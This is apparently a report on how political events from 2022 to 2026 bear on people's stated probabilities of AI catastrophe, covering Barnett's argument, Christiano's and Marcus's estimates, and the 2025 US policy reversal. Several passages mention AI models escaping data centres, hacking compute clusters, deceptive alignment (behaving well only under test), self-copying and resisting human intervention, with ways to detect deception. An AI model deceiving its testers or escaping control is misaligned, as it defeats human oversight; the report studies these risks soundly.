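# Political events as reasons for revising the probability of AI catastrophe

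## What the probabilities mean and which political events are at issue

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably bad, permanent outcome. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term in 2009, in a comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. For years it was an in-joke there and among AI researchers. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and several eminent scientists began to warn about AI. Executives, philosophers and journalists have since given their own estimates, which range from practically zero to above 99%.

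Some people lowered their estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe because governments took up AI safety in 2023, and others raised theirs because the United States turned against AI regulation in 2025. Still others think political events should hardly affect the estimate. This dispute is partly about politics, but it also arises because people use one label for several different quantities, so this section first distinguishes those quantities.

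### A degree of belief, not a frequency

Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", and contrasts it with an airline passenger's chance of dying in a crash, which is based on a century of flight records. AI extinction has no such record and could not have one, because nobody would be left to keep it.

Many of the people who give these numbers would agree. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, told CNN in August 2026 that he put the danger at 10–20% and that anyone offering such figures "is really just making a wild guess". Scribner (2026) quotes that remark in *Here's how AI could kill us all* and adds that there is no scientific method for finding the odds. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), asked readers to treat the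 estimates he published in April 2023 as having half a significant figure. He explained that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything in between.

A p(doom) of 10% expresses the speaker's degree of belief, meaning that they find the catastrophe about as credible as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. Forecasters can normally check such probabilities against many outcomes. If a weather service announces a 10% chance of rain on a thousand days, it should rain on about a hundred of them. A single unrepeatable event can't be checked this way, and Shendruk is right that averaging many people's hunches does not supply the missing data.

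The figures still carry information. When Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against superintelligent AI, debated Dean Ball, a policy analyst, Tegmark gave a probability of more than 90% and Ball gave one of less than 0.1%. That gap largely explains why they want different laws. Revisions can also be wrong. Someone who learns something relevant can change their probability too much, too little or in the wrong direction, whether or not the original figure came from data.

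Christiano has remarked, however, that his own estimate varies from day to day. If a careful person's answer can fall from 66% to 33% within a day, then two figures from the same person a year apart are very weak evidence of what happened during that year, and the stated reason for the change matters more than the change itself.

### Which outcome, by when

The meaning of a probability of AI catastrophe depends on the outcome and period it covers. On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he personally thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade". His estimate covers only outcomes in which everyone dies by about 2036. These details are easily lost. Shendruk quotes him correctly but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030, which would make Hubinger's estimate much more alarming.

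A month later Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, gave an estimate of about 50%. He too was estimating the probability that everyone dies, but his essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (Irving, 2026), sets no date for the deaths. The period it gives, "the next two to 10 years", is when he says human action will decide the outcome. Twelve days after the essay, he posted the same 50% on X, but conditional on somebody building superintelligence. The two estimates are consistent only for someone who is certain that superintelligence will be built.

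Christiano's April 2023 list is the most useful of the three because it gives one person's answers to several different questions. He gave a 22% probability to an AI takeover, in which humanity loses control of its future without necessarily dying. He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and nearly half of that came from causes other than takeover, such as war with new weapons. He gave 46% to humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in any way over the same ten years. Any of these could be called "Christiano's p(doom)", and the last, rounded to 50%, made headlines the following week.

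The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* lists the usual points of confusion about the term. Some speakers count a permanent dystopia and others only extinction, some count only disasters that happen before a year such as 2040, and some leave out disasters that people cause by misusing an obedient AI. Depending on whether misuse counts, a political event can matter a great deal or barely matter. For example, a law that keeps dangerous models away from terrorists lowers the risk of misuse but does little about the risk that a model escapes the control of a law-abiding company.

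### All-things-considered and conditional estimates

Whether an estimate is all-things-considered or conditional matters most for how policy news affects it. An all-things-considered estimate already includes the speaker's guess about how governments, companies and the public will respond to the danger. A conditional forecast leaves out that guess and gives the probability assuming some other event happens, such as nobody taking any further action.

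In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in ten from unaligned AI and one in six from all causes together. These figures assume that humanity will recognize the risks and make substantial efforts to reduce them, which he thought likely. He thought the total risk would be about twice as high, or one in three, if humanity carried on as usual.

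Christiano's figures have the same structure. When a reader asked whether they took prevention into account, he said they did. He put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15% with the efforts he expected, and at around 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. On this view, the expected efforts remove more than two thirds of the danger. Those efforts include voluntary measures by companies as well as government policy. Christiano thought it hard to separate laws from the voluntary measures, and he called the meaning of "no effort" a serious ambiguity in his own number.

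The relation between the two kinds of estimate is a line of probability theory. Write R for an adequate response by governments, and read the upright bar as "given":

P(doom) = P(R) × P(doom | R) + P(not R) × P(doom | not R)

The left side is the all-things-considered estimate. News that governments are more likely to respond raises P(R), which shifts weight from the second term to the first and lowers the total if a response would help. News of a summit or a repeal does not change the conditional forecast P(doom | not R), because that forecast already assumes that no response comes, and the news only changes how likely a response is.

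The first of two complications is that policy news can change a forecast of the risk without "further" action, because what counts as further depends on the date. Suppose someone says in September 2023 that the risk is 40% without further action, and estimates the same risk again in December. The later baseline includes whatever governments did in the autumn, so the figure may fall even though the speaker has not changed their opinion about what unregulated AI would do.

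In this report, an "all-things-considered" estimate accounts for how governments and others are expected to respond to the danger. Forecasters also use the term for an estimate that the speaker has adjusted for what other people believe, and they call the unadjusted figure the "inside view". In June 2024, for example, Hinton gave more than 50% as his own impression and 10–20% after adjusting for other people's views. This report uses "inside view" in its usual sense.

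Many of the most quoted warnings are conditional. *The Problem* (2024) reports that the research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades, expect smarter-than-human AI to bring "an unprecedented catastrophe" if somebody develops it this decade. A government could make the condition less likely by halting the work, but regulating the work lightly would not refute the claim. A reader who mistakes the claim for an unconditional prediction will wonder why good political news never seems to change it.

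### The events

The events at issue run from October 2022 to September 2026. The dates below for 2023 events come from TIME's year-end review of AI policy, and those for early 2025 events come from Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

- October 2022: the US government restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- May 2023: the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
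- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed a 63-page executive order on AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: officials from 28 countries met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.
- 5 November 2024: Donald Trump won the US presidential election.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term.
- February 2025: at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned against "hand-wringing about safety".
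- 23 July 2025: Trump presented the US AI Action Plan in Washington, at an event that Fortune (2025) covered.
- December 2025: Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.
- May to September 2026: the US government went back to testing new models before their release, and Trump discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping.

The extinction statement is the only event on the list that did not come from a government. Its signatories wanted governments to give the danger the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war, which Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) questioned at the time. The statement is included because it helped prompt the events that followed. According to TIME, fast technical progress and warnings from AI's developers together led governments around the world to react.

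The direction of the events of 2025 is clearer than their effects. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* describes the Action Plan as giving up on AI nonproliferation, the effort to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading between countries, in favour of exporting American AI to allies. But *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026) reports that California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois were still pressing ahead in September 2026, despite the order of December 2025.

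The last line of the list needs the most care, because the events of 2026 give grounds for both encouragement and discouragement. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models, an arrangement close to the one that Trump officials had mocked a year before. In September, however, Trump said that he had no concerns about AI extinction. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that employees of AI companies and American lawmakers were calling for limits that same week. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought that the United States and China share a risk but that their rivalry could keep them from dealing with it.

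The cause of the government's return to testing was also not political. Platformer traces the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that officials came to see it as a threat to national security. A person who revised a p(doom) that spring might have been reacting to the new policy, to the model that caused it, or to both, and the two would move the estimate in opposite directions.

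### Three positions, and what counts as a political revision

People who lowered their estimates after 2023 reason that they had expected governments to ignore the danger, but governments did not. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, dated the opening day of the Bletchley summit, Barnett (2023) called this earlier expectation "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" and argued that substantial regulation would probably arrive by default.

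People who raised their estimates after 2025 reason that the country with most of the leading AI companies has dropped its precautions and chosen to race. Kelly and Martin, in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, argue that the plan increases the danger from artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work.

The remaining camp holds that policy news should barely change the probability, because the outcome depends on how hard alignment is and no government measure so far comes close to what safety would require. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state this view as a conditional in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the twelve months since the book and begins with what AI agents had learned to do.

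To measure how often politics changes the figures, this report counts a revision as political only if a person gives a probability, later gives a different one for the same outcome, and names a political event as a reason. If someone cites both a law and a new model, the revision is partly political, and both reasons should be recorded. If someone halves an estimate in November 2023 and attributes the change to a research result, the revision is technical, even if it coincided with the AI summit at Bletchley Park.

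An expression of alarm or relief counts as a revision only if it comes with a changed probability. Kelly and Martin write of a "non-trivial possibility" that such AI threatens human existence, but they are making a political argument, not revising an estimate. Christiano, who went on to lead research at the US AI Safety Institute, is a harder case. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He sounds more worried than he did in 2023. But "meaningful" could be 5% or 50%, and "the very near term" is a different period from the one in his old estimates, so nobody can tell whether his estimate has changed, or by how much.

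The rule tends to miss cases because people often misidentify their own reasons. A year of discouraging headlines may make a forecaster more pessimistic, even if the forecaster cites only benchmarks when asked. The rule can also include false cases, since a well-known event is a convenient way to explain a change of mood. The alternative is to match revisions to events by date, but there were so many events in the four years that nearly every revision would fall close to one.

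## The case that government attention in 2023 lowered the risk

Many people who wrote about AI catastrophe before 2023 assumed, usually without saying so, that the public and governments would notice the danger too late or do little about it. In the autumn of 2023, a number of people thought they had evidence against that assumption, and so a reason to lower their p(doom).

### The assumption of an inattentive humanity

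In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the AI trends group Epoch, collected examples of the assumption that society would do little about the dangers of AI. One was a story by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, written in 2022 as an attempt at a realistic account of the coming decades. In the story, somebody uses an AI model to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, another model tries to escape its data centre with the help of a cult, and a medical model hacks a large computing cluster. Each time, people worry for a few days and then forget, as they do after an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, who had been calling this expectation "sleepwalk bias" since 2016, found the story implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills and have no reason to expect one to lead to a wave of others, but that they would be far more frightened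 by harm from a new technology that grows more powerful every year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky held a starker version of this view. In 2013 he predicted that as AI improved, the rest of society would see each breakthrough as just another press release. In 2017 he argued that there would be "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence, meaning no event after which everybody knows, and knows that everybody else knows, that it is time to act. Barnett traced this view to a scenario Yudkowsky described in a 2011 debate, in which a small team in a basement finds a deep insight, builds an AI that can reprogram itself, and sets off an intelligence explosion within weeks or hours. The public would be indifferent in that scenario because it would have nothing to see until the explosion was over. Instead, ChatGPT came out and, according to TIME, had more than a million users within five days.

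One of Barnett's readers thought this unfair to Yudkowsky. The reader took the basement to stand for the claim that a few insights might be enough to build such a machine, not for a prediction that nobody would be watching. The objection matters because gradual, public progress could still end in a sudden jump, and governments that kept pace with AI in 2023 might then fall behind within months.

### What governments did

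President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 mainly set reporting requirements. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*, a company planning to train a general-purpose model with significantly more computing power than GPT-4 had to notify the government before it started. It then had to report how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and share the results of its red-team tests, in which people try to make a system do harm. Operators of large computing clusters had to report them to the Department of Commerce, and foreign customers of American cloud companies had to prove their identity. Biologists with federal funding could order synthetic DNA only from laboratories that screen orders for dangerous pathogens.

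None of this obliged a company to make a model safe, or to hold back a model that did badly in tests. The Center for AI Safety pointed this out at the time, and valued the order mostly for letting the White House see what developers were doing. Many of the other provisions told government departments to write guidance or reports. Experts who spoke to TIME thought Biden had gone about as far as a president can without a new law.

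At Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration. They stressed the risks of powerful AI, held developers responsible for the safety of their systems, and promised to cooperate. The declaration mentions catastrophic harm but not extinction. A few days earlier, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had quoted the extinction statement in a speech and warned that humanity could "lose control of AI completely". The leading companies also published their safety policies for the summit. Researchers found that many of these policies fell short of the practices the British government had recommended, and that no company let safety testers check the data behind its models.

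The two AI safety institutes were meant to supply the expertise that governments lacked. The British institute would test new kinds of AI for capabilities such as deceiving human operators, copying themselves without help and adapting to human attempts to intervene. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would develop guidelines and tests for advanced models. The executive order had told NIST to develop standards for red-teaming.

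### Barnett's argument

Barnett noted that governments had done all this while AI was still relatively harmless and its economic effects were tiny. He reasoned that they would react more strongly as the systems grew more powerful and more people came to fear losing control of them. He did not think the measures of 2023 were sufficient, but he expected rules to become stricter and broader, as they had for many earlier technologies.

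Barnett found deception the hardest case. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had told him that governments would still not adopt any system of tests that could withstand "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well because it is being tested. Barnett doubted this for the same three reasons he had expected regulation at all: people think ahead and often, though not always, listen to well-informed experts; AI will improve noticeably over years rather than all at once, which gives researchers time to study individual models and demonstrate their failures; and people naturally care whether AI kills them.

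He gave a 60–90% probability that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 that included sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. If AI transforms the economy before then, he put the probability at 75–94%. His examples of such requirements included testing a model in a simulation, questioning it after altering its weights to make it effectively drunk, having a separate "lie detector" model assess its answers, and looking for hidden motives in its internal workings.

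Of the three reasons, the argument depends most on the one about gradual progress, which is a claim about technology. Someone who expects AI to go from useful to uncontrollable in a few weeks can agree with everything Barnett says about 2023 without changing their p(doom). Barnett also forecast that rules would exist, but did not claim that the methods they required would catch every deception. He allowed that governments might act aggressively and still do little about extinction, either because they designed the measures badly or because alignment is so hard that only a worldwide halt would help, though he saw no strong evidence that it is that hard.

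Barnett worried more about clumsy rules than about a lack of rules. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 to stop piracy. The law made it a crime to get around digital locks even when nobody infringed a copyright, and some people blame it for discouraging cryptography research. So although Barnett predicted regulation, he did not want as much of it as possible. In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread he had started in 2020, he listed views that made him more optimistic about AI than most of his peers and less likely to support heavy regulation.

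Barnett's essay gives no p(doom) for either before or after the events. He wrote that he had been predicting broad safety regulation for more than a year, so the events of autumn 2023 were roughly what he expected and gave him little reason to revise anything. His argument is aimed at people whose estimates assumed that governments would pay little attention to AI risk. How far they should lower their estimates depends on how much that assumption had raised them, which few of them had ever stated.

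### Where the forecast stands

Barnett turned his prediction into a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. In early February 2026, traders put an 82% chance on the US adopting rules before 2035 for uncovering AI deception, which was within his original range. The figure is listed on the page for a related question, *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, which resolved "no". That question asked whether the US would act to make it illegal for leading companies to publish models with dangerous capabilities.

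Other forecasters are less confident about similar questions. In June 2026, the 34 people who had answered a question on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 45% chance that the United States would, before 2035, require some AI developers to have accredited evaluators check their systems for catastrophic risks. Part of the gap comes from the wording, since a law could require companies to test for deception without involving an accredited outside body. Still, the gap between 45% and 82% is large for two events that depend on similar political conditions.

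Bettors thought new federal AI safety rules were unlikely in 2026. In May, on Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, they gave a 26% chance that a law or executive order would that year impose any new safety requirement based on a model's general capabilities. A month later, in Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026), they gave a 35% chance to binding federal rules for models as capable at hacking as Anthropic's strongest. That market had only seven traders, and according to its description, no comprehensive federal framework of this kind was yet in place. Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025, although the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* said he would likely restore some of it.

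More than eight years remain, so none of this refutes Barnett. But traders who still put the probability at 82% are counting on a change that had not happened by the middle of 2026. They also have little incentive to correct a wrong price, because the bet uses play money and doesn't pay out until 2035.

The price also doesn't measure whether the rules would work. One early bettor on "yes" told Barnett that, unless superintelligence arrived first, the problem of testing for deceptive alignment and fixing it would probably still be mostly unsolved in 2035. In February 2026 about 25 researchers from companies, universities and government safety institutes met in San Francisco to discuss how to detect deception in AI systems. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, one aim was to find out where the field agreed on what a detection method should do. The field would need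 to settle those requirements before a regulator could require such a method.

### How surprised people were

Barnett quoted reactions to the executive order from Aaron Bergman, David Manheim and Peter Wildeford. Bergman asked whether he was crazy to think that, five years earlier, there had been about a 1% chance of the US government doing something at least this good relative to AI progress. Manheim agreed, and was increasingly convinced that the world was getting into position to address the risks robustly, unless AI takes off very soon or safe AI is impossible. He thought failure was still very possible. Wildeford wrote that AI capabilities were advancing faster than expected but that the policy response was "much better than expected".

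Schubert concluded that if people were seeing an outcome they would have placed in the best 1% of possibilities, their picture of how society works had probably been seriously wrong, and they also needed to rethink other conclusions that depended on it.

SammyDMartin, commenting on *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, explained why so many people had misjudged governments. Those who saw by 2021 how much AI would change watched governments do nothing and concluded that governments were incapable. In his account, officials had not yet understood the evidence, and they acted once they did. He put the events at about the 60th percentile of what he had expected, slightly better than the median.

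These remarks are strong evidence of surprise, but none of the four people Barnett quoted gave a revised p(doom) with them. The direction of any revision is not obvious either, since Wildeford reported one surprise that should raise the estimate and another that should lower it. Harrison Durland, another commenter, wanted case studies of how often "political gesturing and talking" leads to real action, because he feared that governments would delay or dilute the measures and move on to the next crisis. He still agreed that people who had expected nothing useful from governments should change their minds.

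### People who changed their estimates

The clearest numerical example comes from the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety. At the end of 2023, someone asked readers there how the year had changed their views on AI. One respondent said their p(doom) had fallen from around 30% to around 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had caused governments to take AI seriously in a way the respondent had not predicted.

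That answer is unusually informative because it separates the writer's reaction to GPT-4 from their reaction to how governments responded. GPT-4's abilities had hardly surprised the writer, apart from its handling of images as well as text, and their view of how soon advanced AI would arrive had not changed. They were surprised that a model they found unremarkable had startled governments so much. The revision is political by the definition used here, although "mainly" allows for other reasons. In the same answer, the writer said they had become less worried about misalignment over the next five years, and more worried about misuse, because language models did not seem to pursue goals of their own by default.

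The case is limited evidence. The fall is small, well within the range over which Paul Christiano said his own answers varied from day to day, and the writer was about to start work at the UK institute. People who believe that government testing reduces the danger are more likely to take such a job, and then have a motive to keep believing it. But others can assess the writer's reason, which is that a field of AI evaluation takes years to mature and so has to exist before misaligned AI becomes an imminent threat.

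Another reader, who gave no figures, replied that their p(doom) had fallen because of a "dramatic shift in the Overton window", the range of ideas that people can voice in mainstream politics without seeming absurd. They called the fall moderate but not massive, because advanced AI also seemed closer than before. They were far more optimistic about policy, and thought tests of AI models were more likely to be useful now that governments and companies were open to them.

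The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gathered a larger sample at the start of 2024 by asking his followers whether their p(doom) had gone up or down over the year, and he reported the replies in *AI #45*. Alyssa Vance and Mowshowitz himself both said theirs had gone down, though neither gave a number. Vance lowered hers mostly because the public, government agencies, AI companies and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton had responded much faster than she expected. Mowshowitz lowered his partly for that reason and partly because AI had improved more slowly since GPT-4 than he had feared.

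Mowshowitz saw nobody dispute that the world had reacted more sanely than expected. Even Yudkowsky said the public had responded more sensibly than he had predicted. Yet about as many people had raised their estimates as had lowered them. The respondents were self-selected, so the proportions mean little. But if nearly everyone agreed that the political news was good and many still became more pessimistic, the news did not outweigh whatever else they had learned that year.

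An exchange from the spring of 2023, before most of the government measures, suggests another explanation. One participant, whose own scenario had AI taking over in 2027, had become somewhat more hopeful. They thought the world was on course to avoid a future in which the big companies unite, call their systems safe and convince the government for so long that it acts too late. They thought the most likely bad future was still possible, in which the government regulates but fails to gain any significant time, because companies weaken the rules or because nobody will slow down while racing China. Another participant replied that events were going better than their median prediction, but their p(doom) had still gone up. Most of their hope had rested on futures in which AI stalled below human level or humanity handled the risk exceptionally well, and those were being ruled out too.

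The reply is coherent, because a government response somewhat better than expected rules out both the worst cases and the best ones. If only an excellent response would have prevented catastrophe, learning that the response is merely decent should raise the estimated probability of catastrophe.

### Whether regulation comes by default

Barnett thought the timing of the measures strongly suggested that impressive language models had prompted them, rather than any special push by effective altruists. Many of his readers disagreed. One wrote that these policies "did not 'just happen'", because people worried about AI risk had put a huge amount of work into them, and that the lesson was to do more of it. On the EA Forum, Ulrik Horn pointed to a survey-based ranking of AI think tanks that placed two institutes close to the movement above Chatham House, a long-established British one. SiebeRozendal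 gave the ranking little weight but agreed with the general point, arguing that years of groundwork had made concern about the danger respectable, which made it easier for scientists of Hinton's standing to study the arguments and speak openly.

Barnett replied that he was not recommending complacency, only that people should shift their effort to the problems least likely to be solved without them. He also saw little value in predicting what would happen if the campaigners did nothing, because they would almost certainly go on campaigning. This is a fair defence of the forecast, since an all-things-considered p(doom) should account for campaigners along with everyone else. But it does not justify the word "default", which matters for judging how long the attention of 2023 would last. Attention driven by growing public alarm at ever more powerful AI would survive a change of government, whereas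 attention that depended on a few well-placed advisers might not.

Barnett was evidently right that governments regulate AI without prompting from people who worry about human extinction. China regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022, and in 2023 it required developers of generative AI to evaluate their training data and red-team their models' outputs, although fear of extinction has had much less influence there than in Britain or the United States. The European Union announced its plan for a comprehensive AI law in April 2021, as TIME notes, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT was released.

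Without influence from people worried about extinction, governments may not focus on catastrophic risks when they regulate AI. China's standard for red-teaming has its own definition of misbehaviour and does not concentrate on such risks. In Europe, the provisions on the most powerful general-purpose models were among the hardest to agree on. France, Germany and Italy pushed for lighter rules in November 2023, and the talks stalled before supporters of stricter rules prevailed in December. The reader who raised the Chinese and European examples thought that concern about extinction had shaped key parts of Biden's order. This reader suggested that the order would otherwise have looked more like the administration's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document about matters such as discrimination and privacy. Barnett replied that he drew the same lesson, that there was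 plenty of appetite for regulation and the difficulty was making it effective.

The UK institute fits this pattern. SammyDMartin took its plans as near-proof that governments would not overlook deception, since Britain was paying to test for a behaviour that he believed nobody had yet observed. But the institute grew out of a task force led by Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly called for slowing the race to "God-like AI", and it planned to work with outside researchers who already feared deceptive models. The government's choice to listen to these people is evidence against the assumption that humanity would be inattentive, but it is weaker evidence that the next government, with different advisers, would do the same.

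## The case that the policy reversal of 2025 raised the risk

People who lowered their p(doom) in 2023 because the American government had begun to address AI risk had a reason to raise it again in 2025, when a new administration undid much of that work. How much they should have raised it depends on how much protection the earlier measures gave and what replaced them.

### What the administration changed

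Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. According to CounselStack, a legal database, the revocation was paragraph (ggg) of a larger order, so it is weak evidence of what he thought about AI. Three days later he signed an order about AI alone, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy. He had his advisers review everything that departments had done under Biden's order, and told the departments to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered that aim. If a department could not finish quickly, it had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

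Vice President JD Vance explained the thinking behind the reversal at the Paris summit in February. Platformer reports that he warned excessive regulation might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and suggested that AI companies asking for rules might simply want to crush future competitors.

That same month, the administration was preparing to dismiss the probationary staff of NIST, the agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute. Probationary staff are those recently hired or promoted, and they included many of the government's AI experts. Some of the institute's supporters hesitated to protest publicly because they feared that support from people worried about extinction would make it a target. The institute survived, and in June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "innovators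 will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's job had been to develop guidelines and tests, not to license models.

The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July. It contains more than 90 federal actions, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, according to the White House's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump promised that day to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence" (quoted in Pethokoukis, *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, 2025).

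The last of the year's measures was a December 2025 order on state AI laws. Congress had rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes the order as Trump's attempt to get the same result without Congress. The order (Federal Register, 2025) gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The commerce secretary had 90 days to list the "onerous" ones, and states with listed laws would lose part of their federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider whether they could withhold grants from states that would not promise not to enforce such laws. Trump also asked for a draft federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI. The order did not name laws against catastrophic risk as an exception, although it left room to add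 more exceptions.

### How the reversal could raise the risk

Without the reports that Biden's order required, officials depend much more on what companies choose to tell them. If a company's tests suggest that a new model could help somebody build a biological weapon, officials who see the results can warn other agencies, press for a delay or take the evidence to Congress. Otherwise, they may find out only after the release. Officials mainly lose warning time, and this raises the risk only to the extent that somebody in government would have acted on the warning.

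The reversal could also speed up the race between companies and between countries. A company that spends three extra months testing a model for safety gives its rivals three months to catch up or pull ahead. Rules that bind every company reduce this disadvantage, and a government that removes the rules and praises speed restores it. If American leaders announce that their country must win, Chinese leaders have more reason to hurry and less reason to trust an American offer to slow down.

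The Action Plan opens with a declaration that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance". Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had lowered his own p(doom) during 2023, called this "Full Racing Mindset" in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. He objected that the planners promised a golden age after victory and, at that point, mentioned nothing that could go wrong. But the companies were already racing under Biden, whose executive order did little to slow them, so the Trump administration may have changed the official attitude to the race more than its speed.

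International agreement also became less likely. Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit. A British government spokesman said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. According to *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the American delegation had insisted on weakening the text, then rejected it anyway because of its language about diversity. The summit disappointed Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge. He had argued after Bletchley that later summits should keep up the momentum and move towards binding commitments.

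Kelly and Martin base their case against the Action Plan on this loss. They invoke the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious enough possible harm justifies action before there is proof it will occur. They conclude that countries should jointly govern frontier research on artificial general intelligence.

Which of these effects matters most depends on what a person thinks would prevent a catastrophe. Someone who thinks only a worldwide halt would be enough will care most about international agreement, because no halt could work without the country with most of the leading companies. Someone who expects ordinary care to be enough will care more about domestic oversight. The effects also overlap, since a single speech can weaken oversight, encourage a race and discourage allies. A person who raises their estimate separately for each effect may count the same news three times.

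### Gary Marcus's revision

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, raised his p(doom) in July 2025. In May he had told Liron Shapira, the host of the podcast Doom Debates, that AI would probably cause some catastrophe but that human extinction was "vanishingly unlikely". He argued that people are too resourceful, and too varied in their genes and in where they live, for AI to kill them all. He worried more about people misusing AI than about malicious machines, and thought that others could eventually stop even an attack with a home-made biological weapon. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he put his estimate at "maybe 3%".

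Most of the essay is about Elon Musk. Marcus lists eleven things it might take to "really screw up the planet". They include a very powerful person with influence over information and governments, devoted followers, a desire for military contracts, a widely deployed AI that its owner cannot fully control, and a reckless indifference to humanity. Over a few days, he realized that Musk fitted the description. He was first frightened by a remark Musk made on 9 July while presenting Grok 4, the new model from his company xAI. Musk thought that AI would most likely turn out well, but had come to terms with the possibility that it would not, since he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Marcus mentioned this alongside Musk's 2014 warning that AI developers were "summoning the demon" and his plans to build tens of billions of robots.

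Marcus also cited xAI's failure, for days, to stop Grok from producing antisemitic abuse, praise of Hitler and descriptions of sexual violence. xAI said a few small changes had caused the behaviour, and Marcus inferred that the company aligned its models mainly by trial and error. Grok also sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering a question, even one about pizza. Most other leading models did not have these faults, so Marcus took them as evidence about xAI's competence. But he also doubted that any developer could align a model through its training data alone. On the morning he was writing, the Washington Post reported that the Defense Department had begun to use Grok.

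Marcus warned that somebody with Musk's kind of power could release a harmful AI by accident, and he thought the "anti-regulatory regime" of the time increased this danger. He complained that there was almost no regulation of AI or of the robots Musk wanted to build, and he called for liability, audits and international treaties. He also quoted Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT, who said that xAI's conduct showed why voluntary standards were not enough.

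The timing suggests that policy contributed little to Marcus's change of estimate. Trump had revoked Biden's order and Vance had spoken in Paris months before Marcus called extinction vanishingly unlikely, and the Action Plan did not appear until after he had raised his figure. Policy was about as hostile to regulation in May as in mid-July, but his view of Musk and xAI changed in between. He names no law, order or other dated act of government as a reason. Under the definition of a political revision used here, his case is at most partly political, and only if "regime" counts as a reference to the events that produced it.

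The size of the revision is also uncertain. "Vanishingly unlikely" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, so the rise to 3% could be thirtyfold or thirty-thousandfold. The two estimates may also be for different outcomes, because the May estimate was about the death of every human, while the July essay ends with an AI that causes "significant harm to the world".

Marcus still thought his estimate was lower than most in the industry, and he gave reasons for hope. Musk had almost no chance of building a billion robots that decade, Grok was far from general intelligence, and researchers might yet find better alignment methods. He also observed that Musk's political capital was shrinking fast, which eased his worry, though the lack of regulation added to it. In a later essay, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he says he is not a "doomer" and blames the doomers' campaign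 for making AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be.

### Alarm without a new figure

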